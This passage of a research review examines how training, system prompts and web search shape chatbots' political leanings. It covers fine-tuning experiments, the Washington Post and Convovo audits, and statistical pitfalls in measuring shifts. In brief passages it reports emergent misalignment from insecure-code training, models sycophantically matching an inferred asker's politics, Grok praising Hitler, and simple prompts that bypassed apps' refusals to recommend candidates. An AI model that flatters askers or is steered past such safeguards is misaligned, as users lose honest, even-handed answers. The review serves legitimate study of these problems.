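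Kamal and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second questionnaire, 8 Values. Mistral's score for equality changed by about 21 points out of 100 after training on mathematics problems and by about 5 after the political question sessions. They point out that people do not change their politics after reading formulas, and they doubt that such tests measure bias in language models at all.

On the social axis, political data had a different effect from nonpolitical data, but not in a consistent direction. The paper also compares the political and nonpolitical versions of each model directly, and 12 of the 15 comparisons listed for that axis differ at the 1% level. Relative to the nonpolitical data, the political data moved the score one way in six of those 12 and the opposite way in the other six. The conclusion that the two kinds of data have the same effect therefore goes too far, since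 they can produce significant shifts equally often and still produce different ones.

Even these differences are less certain than 80 tests per model would suggest, because the decoding settings made little difference and the tests amount to roughly ten wordings with near-copies. More importantly, the researchers trained each model on each dataset only once for the main comparison. They repeated the training on one dataset with other random seeds (different random starting conditions) and judged the results equivalent, but their evidence concerns the quality of the summaries, not political scores. Falcon's match with the reference summaries ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 between seeds on a common measure. Two runs on the same film reviews might therefore also differ politically, and this study can't show by how much.

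### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Graham and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B | Four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 50 to 200 answers per dataset | Eight existing datasets for ordinary language tasks |
| Contrast | Left, right and sometimes balanced | Political and nonpolitical |
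| Instrument | Judged free text, forced choice and Pew questions | Political Compass and 8 Values |
| Main result | Economics data usually shifts answers toward its own slant | Scores shift after either kind of data |

The missing directional contrast probably explains most of the disagreement. News articles labelled left, right and centre don't push a model in one political direction. Even if they affected its politics, the effect might be no larger than that of film reviews, and there is no intended direction to check it against. Kamal and colleagues measured how far a score moves after fine-tuning of any kind, whereas Graham and colleagues mainly measured how far apart two opposite slants pull a model, and both distances can be large.

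The Political Compass test itself may account for some of the shift. A model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative might agree or disagree more readily with any statement, which would register on the test as a change in politics. But the test does respond to a clear slant, since Rozado's left-wing and right-wing models scored on the intended sides.

The effect also depends on the model. The conversations between voters and chatbots come from Potter and colleagues' study, whose chat models all favoured Biden, so this dataset may well lean left. Fine-tuning on it moved Gemma's social score by 2.0 points in one direction, and Llama's and Falcon's by 1.5 and 1.8 points in the other. In a small model, the other effects of fine-tuning can apparently hide a mild slant in the data.

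### Favourite sports teams

A third experiment compares models fine-tuned in opposite directions on data with hardly any political content. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One version learned to name teams from coastal American states, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and registered nine political questions in advance, each answered with a rating from 0 to 9.

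Both versions changed in much the same way. The original Qwen had put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions. The tuned versions spread their probability more widely, and the centre of the distribution sometimes moved by several points. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did. If Terry had trained only the southern version, its greater support for gun rights would have looked like a successful prediction.

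Terry also asked the models to explain some of their ratings. The original model almost always gave a coherent reason, while the tuned versions often contradicted the rating, took it back or wrote nonsense. The training may have damaged their ability to answer. It may also have taught them to state preferences of any kind, since the original usually answered that it had none. A comparison model trained on favourite colours would have helped separate these effects from those specific to sport.

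The country-music model moved right but the southern-teams model did not, perhaps because a list of team names reveals much less about a person than a hundred opinions about songs. Graham and colleagues think a tuned model may infer what sort of person would give its training answers and then answer other questions as that person. In a similar result outside politics, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences made several models behave badly in general. Further tests pointed to the unpopularity as the cause.

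How far a political lean spreads is less clear. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal and conservative conversations shifted answers less as the questions became less related to the training. But when Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on right-wing economics answers, it shifted further on criminal justice (−0.32) than on new economics questions (−0.23), so similarity to the training subject is not the only influence.

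Zhang and colleagues tried to stop this spread by freezing the neurons they had linked to political stance across topics, so that fine-tuning could not change them. This reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average without weakening the effect on the intended topic. The rest of the spread must come from changes to other parts of the model.

### Choosing a neutral control

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) studies how a model can acquire another model's preference, such as one for a particular animal, by training only on lists of random numbers that the other model wrote. It sets a useful standard by counting the preference as transferred only if it is stronger than in both the model before this training and a copy trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The comparison with the copy controls for the effect of training on lists of numbers in general.

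For political training, the control data should match the partisan data in length, format and tone, so that only the politics differs. DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado trained beside a left-wing and a right-wing model, is not a matched control, because its training texts were far longer than theirs and came from different kinds of source. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers match well in form, but they also train the model to give balanced answers. Equally dry answers about geology would avoid that problem, and comparing the two controls would show how much of the balanced model's shift came from the economics.

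Each version also needs several training runs. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of how training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, used ten runs for the insecure code and six for each control. In one control, the answers contained the same insecure code but the users asked for it for teaching purposes, and the bad behaviour did not appear.

A political version of that control would be easy to build. Researchers could keep the right-wing economics answers but change each question to ask how a conservative economist would argue. If the model's own answers on other subjects still moved right, the wording of the training answers would be enough to cause the shift. If they didn't, the shift would depend on the model learning to give those answers as its own.

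## Political leanings of deployed chatbots

A researcher who fine-tunes a model can train a second copy on neutral data and compare the two. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, because they don't have the base models or the full details of how they were trained. They can test only the finished product, whose answers also depend on its system prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) points out that the answers also depend on any filters that block requests or change replies.

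Audits can still provide some evidence about the effects of training if they hold the other influences fixed. For example, an auditor can put the same questions to two releases of a chatbot, to one release under two system prompts, or to one release with and without web search. Most audits instead compare different companies' chatbots at a single time, which shows where each chatbot falls politically but doesn't measure any shift in its answers.

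### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put politically divisive questions to six models and asked for answers of 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
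|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. If one answer is 3% of the total, there were about 30 questions, and Grok gave 12 left-leaning answers, 10 right-leaning ones and 8 with both sides. Grok would have tied if the reporter had scored one of those 12 as right-leaning. The evidence that Grok leans left is therefore very weak, but it is stronger for GPT-5.5, which gave 24 left-leaning answers and 1 right-leaning one.

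Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced chatbots, but only Gemini usually presented both sides. Grok took one side in nearly three quarters of its answers, favoring each side about equally often.

The main objection to the test is that its 30-word limit leaves little room for a second point of view. When one critic repeated the test without the limit, the share of exclusively left-leaning answers fell to 62% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude. Without any of the *Post*'s writing instructions, which also asked for ninth-grade language, the shares were 34% and 9%.

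The critic also objected to some of the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The scoring counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably say no. Without such questions, the shares fell to 16% and zero.

However, a model can present both sides and still favour one. Even in that last version of the test, AI judges found some preference for the left-leaning arguments in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. The *Post*'s format exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but probably did not create the lean. The Decoder also notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a factually accurate answer could count as left-wing.

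Google told the *Post* that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. The other four companies did not respond.

### Grok under different instructions

Grok is the main public case of a developer trying to move a chatbot to the right. Elon Musk, whose company xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes it, promoted it as an alternative to "woke" assistants. But Rozado found early on that its answers to political questions tended to be left of centre, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023).

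The *New York Times* tested how Grok's answers changed in mid-2025. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and some of the answers. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In early July, after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", it said the left had been.

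By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). The shift was also unsteady. In early July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI's first update after that moved the answers sharply left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. xAI reversed the change within days.

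If the reporters ran every prompt on the same underlying model, the instructions caused these changes, not training. xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without the public chatbot's editorial instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Much of the public Grok's rightward slant in 2025 therefore came from instructions in a text file, which xAI could edit in minutes.

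Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. It cites Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix the answer "in the morning", and the next day's version named low fertility. Fine-tuning could produce an overnight change, but a new system prompt is a simpler explanation, and The Decoder says most of the changes came from prompts.

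Grok has also taken political views from search results. When asked about Israel and the Palestinians in July 2025, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions before answering, the Daily Herald reported. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, knew who had built it, and searched for the company's or Musk's position. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the system prompt to rely on independent analysis. The tendency to search for Musk's views may well have come from training, but the results would depend on what Musk had recently posted.

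### Grok from one release to the next

New releases do involve new training. Rozado found Grok-3 closer to the political centre than other leading models, averaged over four orientation tests. Later in 2025, Brookings repeated Rozado's prompts and found that Grok had moved noticeably right on the Political Compass Test. But the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", so whether Grok appeared left or right of centre depended on the questionnaire.

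*PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-played conversations, found that Grok was the only one of eight models to score right of center on average. Grok averaged −7.8 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), a score not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its scores also varied nearly four times as much between scenarios as those of most other models.

A single average can also hide differences in how a chatbot answers different users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 using the same scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user gradually reveals liberal or conservative views, asks whether abortion should be legal, and then presses twice for a direct answer. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each type of user with each release.

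When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals, with whom it averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. It also answered conservatives more often. If refusals count as 5, the overall average changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72.

Timoneda describes the newer release as significantly more conservative. The answers to liberals fit that description, but the average for moderate conservatives rose to 3.6, a move to the left. That move is uncertain because Grok 3 had answered few conservatives.

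This is the best before-and-after measurement of Grok across releases, because the questions, script and judge stayed the same. Timoneda says it shows that Grok changed but not why. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of training for something else. The two releases may also have run under different hidden instructions.

### Chatbots sold as conservative

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, half of Arya's answers were exclusively left-leaning and only 3% exclusively right-leaning. But in earlier tests by Brookings, Arya was a "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz, the furthest right of the available types, and the most conservative of seven chatbots on the Political Compass.

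Brookings regards Arya's quiz results as a sign of successful fine-tuning, but Gab could have got similar results with a system prompt. Arya picked its quiz answers from a list but wrote short answers for the *Post*, so Gab may have changed how Arya responds to a questionnaire more than how it writes. Gab may also have altered Arya between the two tests. When Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. It also garbled some options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

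Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, is a more useful case because outsiders know something about how it works. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search service. Its answers to Brookings cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet it scored as liberal on both axes of the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. Restricting a chatbot's sources evidently doesn't always change its answers, though many of the sources here had little to do with the questions.

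### Voting recommendations with and without web search

Web search mattered far more in a study of the 2026 US midterm elections by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes the study, which TechCrunch reported in October. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate and not hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, and the two agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

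GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, was a source for 23% of Grok's answers. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and the Associated Press.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off:

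| Model | Democrat | Republican | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" (the parameters that training adjusts), whereas Grok's depends on its searches. The first claim is well supported, since GPT chose Democrats 24 times out of 25 without search, almost the same proportion as with it. But both pretraining and post-training adjust the weights, so the test can't show which of them produced the preference.

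The claim about Grok is less certain. With search off, Grok nearly stopped choosing, so its preference without search is almost unknown. Either its training or an instruction could lead it to search for crime rather than healthcare. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

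OpenAI objected that the study used its programming interface and required the model to choose, while most people use the ChatGPT app, which declined to recommend candidates when asked the same question. Parikh replied that simple prompts bypassed the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same recommendations.

Grok's choices may be specific to American elections. In January 2026, researchers in Spain asked five chatbots which party to vote for, given concerns such as housing or unemployment. UOC's *What if AI decides your vote?* reports that all five, including Grok, recommended the centre-left Socialist party (PSOE) most often.

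Behaviour in the apps can also change within weeks. A Princeton team had about 160 people put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts shortly before the midterms, and did the same with 167 people a week after. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it, most often a Democrat. The questions in the second round were about whom people *should have* voted for, which may account for some of the new recommendations. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a voting-information service that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. Because OpenAI had deliberately added this source, its disappearance looks more like a product decision than a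 result of training.

### The companies' own tests and the US order

OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts written with five political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether the model handles both equally well. OpenAI reasonably argues that such prompts are closer to ordinary use than political quizzes. Brookings objects that the companies disclose too little for outsiders to know how they developed the tests or whether a developer could game them.

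Both companies' training guidelines also call for neutrality. Anthropic said in a 2026 statement that it trains Claude to give different viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) add in *AI Election Policy* that Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. They list the companies' policies but do not test whether the policies work.

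Timoneda's experiment is a partial test, and it found differences that would be missed by the companies' evaluations, which vary the request but not the user. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% to everyone else. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, averaging 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. These results don't show that the even-handedness training failed, because nobody outside the companies knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

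President Trump's 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It doesn't restrict what companies may offer the public. According to Brookings, the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, so a model trained to satisfy it might look conservative on another scale.

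Brookings found no sign that any mainstream chatbot except Grok had moved right in response to politics in Washington. But it tested them only months after the order, when there had been little time for retraining. The *Post*'s later test can't show whether they moved afterwards, because it used different questions and has no earlier results to compare with.

### Which comparisons isolate training

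None of these audits isolates the effect of a training step. The closest ones differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | What changed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*: Grok under successive system prompts | Instructions | Effect of the system prompt, if the model was the same |
| Convovo: the same model with and without search | Web access | Effect of search |
| Timoneda: Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Training, and possibly hidden instructions | Combined shift between releases |
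| *Washington Post*: six companies' models | Nearly everything | Placement only |

GPT's choices without search come closest to measuring what training left in a commercial model, but they show only where the finished model stands, not how far post-training moved it. OpenAI's base model might have preferred Democrats just as strongly. Comparing releases does measure a shift, but only between two finished products. If a company retrains an assistant to be more neutral, the new release could be to the right of the previous one even though post-training as a whole still moves the base model left.

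Open system prompts help narrow down the causes of a chatbot's political leanings. xAI publishes Grok's. To test a method for detecting ideological steering from a chatbot's outputs, *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote the Grok 4 prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on prompts of this length. The method can alert outsiders to a change in behaviour, but finding the cause still requires access to the model.

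The companies could settle the matter by testing the versions they saved between training stages, with no system prompt and no web search. Outsiders can do part of this for models with downloadable weights. Timoneda ran Google's Gemma and models from Mistral and DeepSeek on local computers, so the companies' servers could not have added a system prompt.

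## Whether shifts can be measured more reliably than positions

Subtracting one model version's score from another's cancels out the errors they share. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* when they say that noise in a test affects the measurement of a model's absolute position more than the measurement of its movement on the same test.

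But post-training changes both how a model answers questions and which side it takes, so a base model and its chat version may share fewer errors than one would hope.

### What subtraction removes

A model's score on a questionnaire has four parts:

$$S_{m,i}=L_m+c_i+u_{m,i}+\varepsilon$$

Here *L* is the lean of model *m*, *c* is an error that questionnaire *i* adds to every model's score, *u* is an error specific to that model on that questionnaire, and ε is chance variation between runs. For example, a loaded statement that pushes every respondent to the left adds to *c*, and a base model's habit of picking the first option adds to *u*.

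Subtracting the base model's score from the chat model's gives

$$S_{\text{chat},i}-S_{\text{base},i}=(L_{\text{chat}}-L_{\text{base}})+(u_{\text{chat},i}-u_{\text{base},i})+(\varepsilon_{\text{chat}}-\varepsilon_{\text{base}})$$

Subtracting the scores removes the shared error *c*. The specific errors cancel only if they are equal, and the noise is about 1.4 times as large as in a single score.

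Repeating the test reduces the noise but not the other errors. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, work this out for a different task, in which models estimate what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. The expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates is

$$\text{bias}^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where *V* is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between the estimates' errors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. The same arithmetic applies to political scores, so a hundred runs of one questionnaire can give a very precise wrong answer.

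A shift is more accurate than a position if the shared error, *c*, is large enough or the specific errors are similar enough. Leaving noise aside, suppose the specific errors average zero, have the same typical size σ in both versions, and have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error is then *c*² + σ² for a position and 2σ²(1 − ρ) for a shift. If ρ is above one half, the shift is always more accurate. If the specific errors are unrelated, the shift is more accurate only when the shared error is larger than σ. For example, with unrelated specific errors of 0.2, the typical error of a shift is 0.28, while that of a position is 0.36 if the shared error is 0.3 and 0.22 if it is 0.1.

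Reporting the direction of a shift requires less accuracy than reporting its size. The reported direction is correct unless the remaining errors push the opposite way by more than the true shift, so it is much safer to report for large shifts than for small ones.

The equation also assumes that each model has a single lean that different questionnaires all measure. Aldahoul and colleagues reject this assumption and describe a model as having a family of answer patterns, which depend on the role and instructions in the prompt. On that view, some of the error in the equation is real variation in the model's answers between situations.

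### Positions change with the comparison group

Aldahoul and colleagues compared their models with American legislators and judges as well as voters. For the legislators, they asked each model to vote as a member of the House of Representatives in 1,221 congressional votes held since 2007. On the main partisan dimension, most models looked moderate and fell between the two parties. But on the voter scale, every model was on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative ones were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

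Part of the reason is that members of Congress are more sharply divided than voters, so the same answers look more moderate when compared with theirs. That alone would shift every model in the same way and keep their order the same, but the order also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when compared with legislators and among the most liberal when compared with voters, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. The specific errors must therefore be large, unless these models take different sides on bills and on survey questions.

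Faulborn and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they ranked their 11 models from left to right on both the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.60 for cultural questions and 0.71 for economic ones. If there were no ties, the two surveys gave opposite orders for 11 of the 55 possible pairs of models on culture and 8 on economics.

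Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reports a larger change. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then had eight of the leading models vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. In these votes, most of the eight agreed most with the centre and centre-right. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

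Barmettler attributes the difference to the contrast between abstract questions and concrete decisions, but the two tests also differed in other ways. Smartvote offered four levels of agreement, and the referendums allowed only yes or no. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts gave only a summary. Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time, and 92% in close votes. A model that relied on memorized results would agree with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland are often centrist.

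### Wording, answer format and the person asking

The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's measured position while the direction of the shift between two models stays fairly stable, as Faulborn and colleagues found when they varied how they introduced the statements. With "Give your opinion on the provided statement", the base model Llama 2 7B came out moderately left-wing. With "Please respond to the provided statement", it came out strongly right-wing, while its chat version was still on the left. The chat model was further left than the base model with both wordings, but the measured gap was much larger with the second.

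Röttger and colleagues had raised this concern in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which tested models on the Political Compass with different prompts. According to Faulborn and colleagues' summary, changing the prompt's introduction significantly altered the models' positions, and forcing models to choose an option produced different patterns from letting them answer freely.

A later audit seems to contradict them, but it tested only small changes in wording and no base models. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models three political questionnaires with ten different introductions. Differences between the models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, and the introductions for less than 2%. The introductions were close synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on".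 Faulborn and colleagues varied the wording more, for example by asking whether a statement was true.

Bućan and colleagues got almost the reverse result when they kept the questions fixed and changed the system prompt. They gave seven chat models 12 political personas, from a moderate economic leftist to a hardline authoritarian. Differences between prompts accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for under 3%. As they point out, the two studies' results differ because the studies varied different things. A small percentage for wording therefore means only that the wordings tested made little difference to those models.

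A much smaller change to the prompt can also reverse a model's position. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six chat models the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%.

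Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the default answers are also tailored to a presumed asker. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On a smaller set of questions, 75% of the replies identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted. These replies are weaker evidence than the changed answers. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of a prompt may not reflect what drives its output, and a left-leaning model might name its own answer as the one the asker wants.

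If post-training makes a model better at predicting what an asker wants, some of the shift from base to chat model could come from that skill. Anyone who asks the way a pollster does would still see the shift, but conservative users could see a smaller or even reversed one. Törnberg and Schimmel tested no base models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by testing the base and chat versions of a model with several kinds of asker.

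In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam argues that a forced-choice test cannot distinguish a preference for liberal policies from default answers that happen to count as liberal. This is a serious objection to calling a model left-wing in general. It matters less for the claim that training moved the model's forced-choice answers to the left, which can be true even if only the defaults changed. A separate test with free-text answers is needed to find out whether the change carries over to ordinary conversation.

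### A false shift from random answers

A base model's random answers can create a false shift larger than any error in the chat model's position. Suppose both versions lean −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the base model answers at random 80% of the time and the chat model 10%. They score −0.12 and −0.54, a false shift of 0.42. In the equation, the base model's specific error is +0.48 and the chat model's is only +0.06, so very little cancels.

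Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The base models' near-uniform answers come close to an error rate as high as 80%. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the answers of any US state's population. Even GPT-4, whose answers most resembled people's, was closer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

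Many of these questions are about a person's sex, income or health insurance, which a language model doesn't have. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in the Pew opinion questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Models seemed to match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread, including the moderate, lower-income and Christian groups that the base models in that study had resembled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the reported shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people after RLHF could be an artifact too.

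But Aldahoul and colleagues' base models usually gave the same answer when the options were swapped. The two findings are compatible. If a base model gives "Support" a probability of 55% in either order, its answers are split almost evenly, but its most likely answer is the same both times. Aldahoul and colleagues used the most common answer over repeated runs, so their scores can detect a weak preference that would look nearly random in the probabilities.

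A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, gives an idea of how much randomness their check allows. Suppose a model answers at random a fraction *e* of the time, independently in each order, and otherwise always gives the same answer. With two options, its answers in the two orders agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-e)^2\right]=1-e+\tfrac{e^2}{2}$$

An agreement of 0.85, the lowest level consistent with their report, gives an *e* of about 0.16.

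Answering at random 16% of the time is too little to explain the larger shifts. Qwen's chat model gave 20% conservative answers in 2022, while its base version gave 46%. If the base version had the same lean as the chat model but answered at random 16% of the time, it would have given about 25% conservative answers, because half of the random ones would be conservative.

The independence assumption may be too generous. A model might guess on the same difficult questions in both orders and answer the rest consistently. Agreement would then be 1 − *e*/2, so an agreement of 0.85 would allow an *e* of 0.30. The table shows how much randomness the base model would need for the whole shift to be false, and what agreement that would produce under each assumption. It treats the chat model's answers as free of randomness, which is the most favourable case for a false shift.

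| Model family | Random answers needed | Agreement if the guesses are independent | Agreement if the same questions are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Falcon 3 | 57% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 0.76 | 0.86 |

All three base models had agreement above 0.85, so random guessing cannot explain the shifts in Qwen and Falcon. It could explain Llama's smaller shift, but only under the less favourable assumption.

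The calculation covers only random answers, not a tendency to answer "Support" to everything, which would pass the order check. Barmettler found a similar tendency in two deployed chat models. Grok voted No on 94% of the referendums and Mistral's model on 83%, at similar rates whether a Yes vote was progressive or conservative. Of the 48 referendums, Barmettler classified a Yes vote as progressive in 23 and conservative in 17. A model that voted No on all 40 of these, regardless of their content, would side with conservatives 23 times and progressives 17 times, and so would look slightly right-wing.

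### Refusals and neutral answers

If researchers count neutral answers as zero, those answers pull a model's score toward zero, much as random answers do. When Bućan and colleagues tested models without a persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose the neutral option 6% of the time and Qwen3.6 Max Preview 82%. If two models with these rates both averaged −0.6 on the questions where they took a side, their overall scores would be about −0.56 and −0.11.

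The same thing can happen between two releases of one chatbot. If a company trains an assistant to decline political questions, its score will move toward the centre even if its remaining answers are just as partisan. Training it to answer more readily will move the score away from the centre. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi object in *POW* that a single position hides which views a model will endorse, stay neutral on or refuse to express. Their objection also applies to a single measure of shift, which hides changes in all three.

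Leaving refusals out of the score does not solve the problem, because a model may refuse selectively. Suppose a model gives six left-wing and four right-wing answers to ten questions, which is a score of −0.2. If further training makes it decline three of the questions it used to answer from the right, and changes nothing else, its score becomes −0.5 when refusals count as neutral and −0.71 when researchers drop them. Both scores look like a move to the left, although the model has adopted no new left-wing positions. It has become less willing to answer, which may still be a political change for its users.

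Researchers can separate the two by reporting the refusal rate for each side and calculating the shift only on questions that both versions answered. In this example, that shift would be zero.

### The ends of the scale

How far a model can move depends on where it starts, which can affect comparisons of left and right shifts. In a study by Bućan and colleagues, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and the left-wing one by 38. By shift size, the models were easier to push right, even though the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end of the scale (8 points away) than the right-wing persona did (11 points away).

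The models mostly started on the left, so they had further to move to reach a target on the right. Bućan and colleagues call the distance moved *displacement* and the closeness to the target *proximity*, and recommend reporting both. They attribute the difference between leftward and rightward shifts to where the models started, not to the models following right-wing instructions more readily.

On another axis, which runs from authority (0) to liberty (100), the starting point explains only part of the difference between the two personas' shifts. The models began at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 points and the libertarian persona moved them 29. As shares of the room available in each direction, these shifts are closer but still unequal, at 89% and 67%.

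Törnberg and Schimmel's results also depend heavily on the unit. They report that models moved eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one, using the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and each party's. The ratio is about three when measured by the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats, using the midpoints of the reported ranges. It is about 1.8 when those shares are converted to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale. All three measures show the same direction for both movements, but the eightfold ratio is much less secure.

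Stronger pressure does not always produce a larger shift, either. Five of the seven models Bućan and colleagues tested scored less left-wing on economics with the most radical left-wing persona than with the next most radical one. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to how strong the pressure was.

### One shift on three questionnaires

If shifts depend much less than positions on the questionnaire used, different questionnaires should show similar shifts. Sakhawat and colleagues provide a small test of this with the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used three online political quizzes, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, and counted the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer. The numbers are points on each quiz's own scale, so only the directions are comparable across columns.

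| Model and subject | Political Compass | SapplyValues | 8Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, economic | 0.4 left | 1.0 left | 21.2 left |
| Llama 3 70B, economic | 3.8 left | 4.0 left | 15.4 left |
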